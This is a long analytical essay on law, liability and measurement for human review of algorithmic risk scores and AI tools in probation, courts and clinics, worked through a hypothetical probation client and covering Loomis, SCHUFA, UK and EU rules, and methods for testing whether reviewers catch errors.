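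Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its weights secret. The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the score describes groups and that it was not developed for sentencing.

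Loomis lost largely because the trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The judge's statement is weak evidence that COMPAS had no effect, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. In the depression and ADHD experiment, the AI's advice to treat swayed far more of the doubtful physicians than reported being influenced by it.

Two justices wanted clearer rules. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though it is hard for anyone else to tell which a judge has done. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, where an appeals court could read the discussion.

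If Daniel's court were in Wisconsin, *Loomis* would allow the team to use his score, because the opinion lists setting reporting requirements among the proper uses. The duty to give independent reasons concerns sentences, and it is less clear whether it covers a later change in reporting. Even if it did, the judge could satisfy it by truthfully citing Daniel's good attendance. The rule guards against decisions based only on the score, but it would not have brought the sister's phone call into the team's discussion.

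The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Europe: when the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. An agency might expect to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result.

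The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what information it held on her. It gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

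The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement, because the lender that made the decision did not have the explanation, and SCHUFA, which had it, claimed to have made no decision. The Court of Justice closed the gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In OQ's case, the Court of Justice relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal almost every time (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The lawyer Ruth Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Article 22 therefore applies to the company that produces the score as well as to the lender.

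Suppose Daniel's clinic were in Germany and phoned patients only when a vendor's software flagged them. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the software may be deciding who gets a call. The fact that a nurse reads the list would not be a sufficient defense for the clinic. Because the software uses health data, the clinic would also need explicit consent or a law that permits the practice in the public interest.

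The GDPR does not cover authorities that carry out criminal penalties, so Daniel's probation officer would come under a separate EU directive on law enforcement data. That directive has a similar ban. The SCHUFA ruling did not interpret it, but a court could extend the ruling's reasoning to it.

Under the SCHUFA test, it is hard to decide how much reliance is too much. As with the Georgia parole data, a high rate of agreement does not settle the question, because a nurse who agrees with 95 percent of flags is not necessarily deferring to the software.

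The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appears to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The package's AI rules have since become law, but its data protection rules were lagging behind in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

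### Britain: "meaningful human involvement"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban in the British version of Article 22 with permission subject to safeguards. People can ask for information, make their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The ban still applies mainly to sensitive data such as health records, with exceptions. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026.

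The *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, has a separate version of the test for police and probation services. A decision counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an agency must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful.

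The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these laws, explains the phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on the general rules. The person must review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome. They must have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant facts into account. They must do this in every case, so spot checks aren't enough. The organization should record what they did.

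In 2019 the ICO said that decisions may effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they really assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). It later engaged with more than 30 employers about their hiring software. Many called the software decision support, but often no human was meaningfully involved (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026).

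The British rules for probation, though, cover only decisions with an adverse effect, and moving someone from weekly to monthly reporting looks like a benefit. The rules might cover a high score that increased Daniel's reporting, but probably not a low score that reduced contact with him when he was suicidal. Probation can also postpone the human review if necessary for carrying out a sentence, as long as someone reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

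The general rules would protect Daniel better at the clinic. They cover any significant effect, and the ICO's examples include access to medical care. If nobody calls a patient because the software raised no alert, the clinic has arguably let the software decide not to call. The law is much less likely to cover the coordinator's digest, even though the digest left out the tools, because a summary may not count as a "decision."

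The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, after the consultation closed. The ICO plans to use it in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's draft impact assessment reports that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The EU AI Act names automation bias

The EU AI Act regulates the tool as well as the decision. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that assesses the risk of reoffending for law enforcement authorities, AI that helps judges apply the law to facts, and AI that sorts emergency calls. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output ("automation bias"). Agencies that use these systems must choose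 overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI half of the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed above. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. Other older systems must comply only if their design changes significantly, so a private clinic could keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely. The regulation also weakened the duty to train staff, so organizations must now take measures that support AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it.

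Awareness of automation bias gives people little protection against it. Planted errors misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training. Article 14 also requires that people be able to disregard a system, which is easier to prove than that they actually do so.

If Daniel's court were in the EU, the Act might not cover his score, because it is unclear whether a fixed formula counts as AI. A digest tool might also be exempt because its work is preparatory, unless it profiled people.

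### Rules for probation and therapy

Since July 2025, a Virginia statute (House Bill 1642) has required the responsible official to make decisions about bail, sentencing, probation, parole and rehabilitation. Every such decision must involve a human decision-maker, and people can challenge an AI tool's recommendation in any way existing law allows. The statute covers the kind of order the judge signed on Wednesday, and the signature would probably satisfy it. The statute does not specify what the human decision-maker has to know or do.

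In August 2025, Illinois reserved therapy for licensed professionals through its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada also restricted AI in mental health care in 2025.

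In Illinois, Daniel's counselor would have to approve a treatment plan that software wrote, but the Act doesn't require her to form her own view first or spend a set amount of time on it. The Act also bars therapists from letting AI detect emotions or mental states. It is unclear whether this ban covers software that estimates suicide risk from clinic records. If it did, the Act could block both harmful verdicts and useful prompts to ask a patient about suicide.

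In October 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, issued a recommendation on AI in prisons and probation. It advises that technology should assist staff and never replace them, and that human contact should remain central to the work. The recommendation isn't binding, but it comes closest to addressing the danger in Daniel's case, that a score reduces the contact through which staff would notice a crisis.

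American agencies also have voluntary standards from the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank. Its *National Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Guiding Principles* (2025) lists five principles: AI should be safe and reliable, confidential and secure, effective and helpful, fair and just, and democratic and accountable. The last principle requires "meaningful human and democratic control."

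In *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), the Council on Criminal Justice turned the principles into a procedure. Under it, an agency should reject a system that makes autonomous decisions about liberty "without the possibility of substantial human review," unless the agency can fix the problem. Because only the possibility of review is required, a system could pass even if nobody reviews its decisions. But any tool that influences sentencing, parole or similar decisions also needs independent validation and detailed logs, and people must be able to challenge the decisions it influenced.

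The table compares these rules with the six requirements for holding Daniel's probation officer accountable.

| Requirement | *Loomis* | ICO draft | EU AI Act | Council on Criminal Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the underlying facts | Partly, since the tool's weights are secret | Yes | Mainly facts about the tool | Yes |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
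| Competence | Written warnings | Training | Training | Training |
| Duty to give reasons | Yes, for a sentence | A record of the person's role | An explanation, if the affected person asks | Yes, for overrides |
| Protection for dissent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Protection for whistleblowers |

All four give the human authority to refuse, which costs an agency almost nothing. Only the Council on Criminal Justice mentions time, the most expensive thing for an agency to provide. But it requires reasons only for overrides, so agreeing is still easier. None of the four clearly protects an officer whose reasonable override turns out badly.

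### Who is liable when the advice was wrong

If Daniel attempted suicide and his family sued for negligence, they would have to show that a professional owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable member of the profession, and so caused the harm. Following software is not in itself a defense, and a reasonable counselor knows that a reoffending score does not measure suicide risk.

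The counselor is the most legally exposed person in the room, and the law could put her in the moral crumple zone. American judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts, prosecutors have similar protection for much of their work, and probation officers often have partial immunity that varies by state. The counselor, or her employer, is likely to have less protection. She could argue that nobody told her about the tools, but the family would reply that "sister concerned about sleep" should have made her ask. Her licensing board could discipline her even if nobody sued, because her license is personal and she cannot pass her professional duties on to a program.

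Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that current law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm standard care. Doctors who give standard care are generally not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended something else. If they follow the AI away from standard care and the patient is harmed, they are liable, so accepting an unusual recommendation carries legal risk even when it is correct.

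Jurors may not think the same way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they did not judge the doctor more favorably for rejecting it and giving the standard one.

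In a randomized study of radiologists' perceived liability, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when there was no AI, and about 73 percent did when an AI had flagged the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, about 50 percent did, but the difference from the no-AI group could be due to chance. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when told how often the AI was wrong.

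These were online participants reading about general medicine, so the figures may not apply to a real jury in a suicide case. Still, a counselor who knew the figures would have good reason to respond to every alert, to avoid blame for ignoring one, and little reason to fear blame over patients the software did not flag. These incentives encourage the omission errors that alerts can cause.

Software companies usually limit their liability by contract. The EU has expanded their liability with a new product liability directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove negligence, but will still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

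### Can oversight rules make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks most of these rules rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that staff may depart from the algorithm, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot oversee algorithms as these policies expect, because they often defer to bad advice and override good advice. Green concludes that the policies legitimize flawed tools. An agency can answer any criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the human overseer, who then takes the blame when the algorithm fails.

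*Loomis* supports the second step. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, according to Abrahamson. The court also refused to let the company that made COMPAS file a brief. It still approved the tool's use, largely because it expected trial judges to weigh the scores with care. Those judges have less time than a supreme court and no better access to the formula.

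Green would shift the burden to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. Before buying the software, Daniel's court would have to test whether team members notice what a digest leaves out.

People do sometimes correct algorithms. Allegheny's hotline staff partly made up for miscalculated scores, and the Dane County judge imposed far less needless bail than the formula would have. These cases show that oversight can work, which Green's proposal allows for, but not that it will work in a particular office. Most of the policies Green criticizes never required anyone to check whether it did.

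In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer a different defense, that a person in the system can do more than catch errors. The person can also give reasons, treat someone with dignity or answer for the result. Daniel can speak to a judge, which has value even if the judge is no more accurate than the formula. But he gets little of this benefit from a judge who signs whatever the digest suggests. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say what the human is for and to regulate the person and the machine together.

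The more practical objection is that agencies can't easily do what Green asks. Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, a report by Stanford students, find that most police departments, courts and probation units lack the expertise to evaluate AI tools, and warn that the agencies' oversight could be superficial too. They recommend combining features of several kinds of institution instead of copying one, and think sentencing commissions, which are standing bodies with their own research staff, come closest to the right balance. A commission could also misjudge a tool, but it would evaluate each one only occasionally, with time and data, while a probation officer has to catch the tool's errors in every case.

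Green's criticism applies to some rules more than others. When a signature is enough to satisfy a law, as it probably is for Virginia's, the law can make a bad tool look acceptable. The SCHUFA test instead depends on what lenders do with the score, not on their formal authority. Similarly, under the ICO's draft, an organization gets no benefit from having reviewers if they only approve the output. Rules like these give agencies a reason to measure their own oversight, but regulators have to ask for the results.

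## How to test whether human review works

An agency that wants to know whether staff really review a tool's recommendations will probably look first at how often staff override them, because the software already logs overrides. But as with bail and parole, the override rate alone can't show whether staff are judging well.

### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a tool recommends either weekly or monthly reporting for each of 200 people on probation, and 40 of its recommendations are wrong. Staff override 20 of the 200 recommendations. Because there are only two options, each override either corrects an error or introduces one.

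| | Tool was wrong | Tool was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accepted the recommendation | 32 | 148 | 180 |
| Staff overrode it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Staff overrode the tool in 20 of the 200 cases. Eight of those overrides (40 percent) were correct, so staff caught 20 percent of the tool's 40 errors. In the other 12, the tool had been right. The team was right in 156 cases (78 percent), while the tool alone would have been right in 160 (80 percent).

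These staff were not overriding at random. One recommendation in five was wrong, so 20 random overrides would have caught about four errors, and they caught eight. They had some ability to spot errors and still lowered accuracy, because with two options an override helps only if it is correct more than half the time:

change in accuracy = override rate × (2 × share of overrides that are correct − 1)

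Here that is 10% × (0.8 − 1), or −2 percentage points. With the same 10 percent override rate, the team could have been right anywhere from 70 percent of the time, if none of the 20 overrides had been correct, to 90 percent, if all of them had been.

*Bounds for rating override rates* (2012), a paper on bank credit ratings, proposes comparing the override rate with the tool's expected error rate. For example, if staff override 10 percent of recommendations from a tool expected to be wrong 20 percent of the time, they could be overlooking errors, or the tool could be better than the agency thought. An override rate well above 20 percent could mean needless overrides or a worse tool than expected. The comparison is useful for flagging problems, especially when staff never override a tool with known errors. But matching rates don't show that staff are catching the tool's errors, because staff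 could reach 20 percent by overriding only correct recommendations.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. If the eight caught errors involved people in crisis for whom the tool had recommended less contact, and the 12 bad overrides only added appointments, most care teams would accept 78 percent accuracy instead of 80. An agency should therefore count overrides that increase contact separately from those that reduce it.

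### Six measures

| Measure | Formula | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Error-catch rate | Wrong recommendations that staff overrode ÷ all wrong recommendations | The recommendation, the final decision and the right answer for a sample of all cases |
| Override precision | Wrong recommendations that staff overrode ÷ all overrides | The right answer for overridden cases only |
| Harmful switch rate | Correct first judgments that staff changed to wrong ones ÷ all correct first judgments | A judgment that staff save before seeing the advice, the final decision and the right answer |
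| Omission rate | Unflagged problems that staff missed ÷ all unflagged problems | A full check of a random sample of unflagged cases |
| Review time | Median time from opening a recommendation to approving it | Software logs, and a timed trial of careful checking |
| Unaided skill | Errors or warning signs that staff find without the tool ÷ all those present | Similar test cases every few months, starting before the tool arrives |

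Override precision takes the least work of the measures that require knowing the right answer. In the example, someone would have to check only the 20 overrides, but would learn nothing about the 32 errors that staff accepted.

The harmful switch rate depends heavily on which cases an agency counts. Suppose staff judge 150 of the 200 cases correctly at first, then switch to the wrong answer in nine, or 6 percent. If the tool gave bad advice in only 30 of those 150 cases, including those nine, staff switched to the wrong answer in 30 percent of the cases where the advice was bad. An agency should report both figures, along with the number of wrong first judgments that the tool helped correct. Some switches would also happen without a tool, since people do not always judge the same case the same way twice. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a second group judging twice without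 AI would have shown how much of the switching came from ordinary inconsistency.

Omission errors are easy to overlook because nobody opens the cases the AI doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food benefits. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed flagged cases alone. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 27 did, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. Daniel's clinic could similarly ask a random sample of unflagged patients about suicide and record how many were at risk.

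Review time can reveal when an officer approved a summary without reading it, such as a two-page summary approved in eight seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that the officer checked the summary, because one who takes five minutes may have been on the phone. *For the record*, a review of speech software for clinical notes, reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. If probation summaries took as long, checking would take up nearly half of the ten minutes that the Ministry of Justice assumes each transcript saves.

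A probation service should calculate each measure separately for high and low scores, because an average can hide poor review of one group. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes hiring managers who weighed up the applications of successful candidates but rejected low-scoring ones with a click. A probation service might find the opposite, with officers examining every high score but accepting low ones with little scrutiny because a low score means less work.

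### When the right answer is slow or hidden

All of these measures except review time require a known right answer, which criminal justice and mental health services often lack. A new offense may take two years to appear in the records, suicide attempts are rare, and the selective labels problem means teams can't see what would have happened under a different decision.

An agency can start with facts, such as whether a meeting summary matches the recording, because it can check those the same afternoon. In a two-month US pilot, 31 physicians used software that drafted 7,545 clinic notes, and physicians evaluated 356 of the drafts for wrongly included material, omissions, invented details and bias (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. A probation service could do the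 same and also compare each draft with the note the officer filed, to see how many errors the officer caught.

Human review can work well on this kind of task. *For the record* cites research in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent, but omissions may again be harder to catch.

For judgments, the best substitute for a known answer is a blind second review. Another officer decides from the same file, without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first officer's decision, and a small panel discusses the cases where the two decisions differ. This takes time, so an agency would review a random sample plus every decision that sharply reduces contact with someone.

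Agreement between two officers is limited evidence that a decision is right, because they may make the same mistake if they had the same training, or rely on the same incomplete file. If Daniel's officer never logged his sister's call, a second reviewer reading that file would approve monthly reporting too. Reviewers therefore need to phone the client or a relative in at least a few cases.

Outcomes that can be measured sooner also help. The agency can check whether anyone asked Daniel about suicide within a day of his sister's call, instead of waiting to see whether he attempts it.

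### Random periods without the tool

A service can also have its software hide the score in a random half of reassessments. Comparing the two halves, as in Dane County, shows whether the score changes the number of mistakes. The software should choose the cases, because officers would probably choose to work without the score on easy ones.

This method measures what the tool adds for staff who already use it. If those staff have lost skill, as the Polish endoscopists may have, their unaided decisions will be worse than they used to be and the tool will look better than it is. An agency can avoid this by storing a new tool's scores for the first few months without showing them to anyone. Officers' decisions in that period provide a baseline that the agency cannot collect later.

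### Planted errors

Planted errors let a team test reviewers even when the right answers in real cases are unknown, because the tester knows where the errors are. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit guidance, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful.

Nobody should leave a planted error in a live decision. To test review of risk scores, officers can work through closed cases with altered scores. Review of summaries can be tested during ordinary work. Suppose the software changes a client's statement that he has stopped taking buprenorphine to say that he takes it. When the officer clicks "approve," the screen immediately shows the officer the change and restores the correct text before anything reaches the file.

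The errors planted in a test should vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rating teaching videos saw AI ratings that the researchers had sometimes altered. The experts detected 29 percent of the planted errors when the rating was off by two points, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four. A test that uses only large errors will make staff look more careful than they are. The experts trusted the altered ratings less, but they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21 percent) as after a correct rating (17 percent). A test should therefore record the reviewer's final decision as well as whether they noticed a problem.

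A catch rate alone does not show that the tool caused the misses, since an officer might have made the same mistakes without it. Some staff should judge the same cases with no advice, and the difference in error rates between the groups is the harm done by the bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26 percent.

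The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If a team catches 8 of 40, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent. An agency would learn almost nothing about any one officer from 40 errors spread over ten officers, so it should use the results to judge its procedures and leave them out of performance reviews. Staff should also know that the program exists. They may then check more carefully than usual, which distorts a one-off test but is a benefit if testing is continuous.

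Software faults let an agency test human review without setting up an experiment. The miscalculated scores at Allegheny's hotline wrongly labeled some reports as mandatory investigations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff followed 57 percent of these labels, a lower rate than for mandatory labels overall. Researchers could calculate this because they had both the score staff saw and the correct one. An agency that stores every score exactly as staff saw it can run the same analysis whenever it discovers a fault.

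### Staged release

Recidiviz, a US nonprofit that builds software for prisons, probation and parole, has published an account of how it releases a tool that transcribes meetings and organizes what people said. The table is based on that account, *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026).

| Phase | Officers | Most meetings per week | What Recidiviz checks |
|---|---|---|---|
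| 1. Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | 20 | People read every output within two business days |
| 2. Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | 50 | People read every output, and an AI grader runs alongside |
| 3. Capped unsupervised | Up to 10, with full caseloads | 200 | People read 10 percent, including everything flagged |
| 4. General availability | Up to 20 | No limit | The AI grader checks everything, and people read a sample |

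The tool moves to the next phase only if its error rates meet a threshold, which gets stricter with each phase. A sustained rise in errors sends it back a phase, even after full release. Recidiviz grades errors by their consequences. An output is "bad" if it could lead to the wrong official response, such as a note that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite. It is "partial" if it causes inconvenience without that danger, such as an action item assigned to the wrong person. People keep reading every output that the AI grader marks as bad or partial, plus some that it marks as good.

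The early limits prevent a common error from reaching thousands of people, but they can't rule out a rare one. At 20 meetings a week, it takes ten weeks to read 200 outputs. If none of the 200 contains a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. Across Justice Transcribe's 1.5 million meetings, that would be more than 22,000 serious errors. Recidiviz is right to keep checking after launch, both for this reason and because the underlying models can change.

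Inagaki's article gives neither the thresholds nor the error rates, and the reviewers work for the organization that makes the tool. The phases also test the software more than the officers, but an agency could test both with almost no extra work. Someone reads every output in the first two phases, so the agency could record each error that person finds and whether the officer had already corrected it. If officers caught only a fifth of the errors, the agency would find out before relying on them to check 200 meetings a week.

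The Council on Criminal Justice recommends similar checkpoints, with documented approval before each phase of adoption and a formal reassessment at least once a year. Neither Recidiviz's phases nor the Council's require staff to reach a minimum catch rate before expansion, and agencies should add that requirement.

### Could review make a good tool worse?

The staff in the worked example made a decent tool slightly worse, and experiments suggest that this is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze newer experiments, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The table gives the results in Hedges' g, which divides a gap by the typical spread in results. By convention,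 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People do better with AI than without it, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The second finding is the one that matters for this objection, and it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because the others come from experiments that didn't test the AI alone. The researchers also checked only about 30 papers by hand at each step of the automated analysis.

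The average hides a sharp difference. When people were better than the AI in the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lost accuracy (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design and the same participant pool for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
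| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

As AI improves, more tasks will come to resemble the hotel reviews, and diagnosis is already heading that way. In a study published in Science in October 2026, Microsoft's system questioned simulated patients and ordered tests step by step, as a doctor would. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. In an earlier Science study that included real emergency patients, an OpenAI model matched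 and often outperformed doctors (Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026)).

If those physicians had reviewed the AI's hard cases and overridden it whenever they disagreed, they would have changed far more diagnoses from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In such cases, requiring a human to make the final decision is worse for patients, and defenders of human review should admit it.

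It is less clear that care teams are in this position. The bail studies gave mixed results. In Dane County the formula was harsher than the judge, while in the study by Angelova and colleagues the algorithm did better than most judges' overrides. The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so its findings have little bearing on the risk scores in Daniel's file and more on drafts and summaries. Nobody seems to have compared a treatment court team alone, its tool alone, and the two together.

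Combining human review with AI sometimes clearly helps. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who check whether a creditor has met the legal requirements to win an uncontested case against a debtor. With an assistant that cited passages in the file, reviewers' accuracy rose 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to about 94 percent, and they worked 24 to 34 percent faster. The citations probably mattered, because reviewers could look up each claim.

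An agency has to run the three-way comparison for each task. If the tool alone performs best and accuracy is the only concern, as may be true of sorting documents, reviewing every case is hard to justify, and auditing a sample would be enough.

### What accuracy leaves out

Setting Daniel's reporting schedule is a different kind of task, partly because some of the facts never reach the record. In Microsoft's study, the AI could find what it needed by asking, because the simulated case contained the answer. The most important fact about Daniel came from his sister by phone. Grading a tool against stored records can't show that it missed something the records also lack, so this kind of test will overstate the tool's accuracy for people like him.

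This argument has a limit, because software that could phone Daniel's sister might also learn about the tools he gave away. The argument also supports having people gather facts more than it supports letting them overrule a score on instinct. If staff record a reason for each override, as the ICO's audit guidance already expects, an agency can separate overrides based on new facts from those based on instinct. In the worked example, suppose eight of the 20 overrides cited a fact the tool did not have, and six of those were correct. The other 12 cited nothing new, and two were correct. If the agency had accepted only overrides that cited a new fact, the team would have been right in 160 + 6 − 2 = 164 cases, or 82 percent, which is better than both the tool alone and the staff's actual result.

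These numbers are invented, but an agency can run the same analysis on its own override log. Staff would soon learn what to write, so someone would have to check a sample of the cited facts. The analysis also fits the 2026 finding that people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues call that result exploratory. Only three of the experiments in their 2024 analysis assigned separate parts in advance.

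Measuring accuracy also doesn't test whether a court or agency gave the person the reasons it owes them. If the judge orders Daniel to report twice a week, Daniel can fairly ask why. "People with your record reoffend more often" may be true and may even justify the policy, but it gives him nothing he can dispute or change. A language model could write him a more personal explanation, but that explanation might have nothing to do with the decision. The reasons he is given must be ones that someone actually weighed in making the decision.

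The right to contest an automated decision, which British law protects, matters for similar reasons. Daniel may know that a missed appointment in his file was the clinic's mistake. He needs someone who can hear that and change the result, even if the people who hear such challenges are less accurate on average than the tool. An agency may reasonably give up some accuracy to provide that review.

Successful challenges are also useful data, since each one identifies an error that staff let through. But people challenge decisions they see as harmful, and Daniel would have no reason to contest a move to monthly reporting, even in the week when it could lead to his death. The agency has to look for errors of that kind itself, through second reviews of low scores and calls to families.
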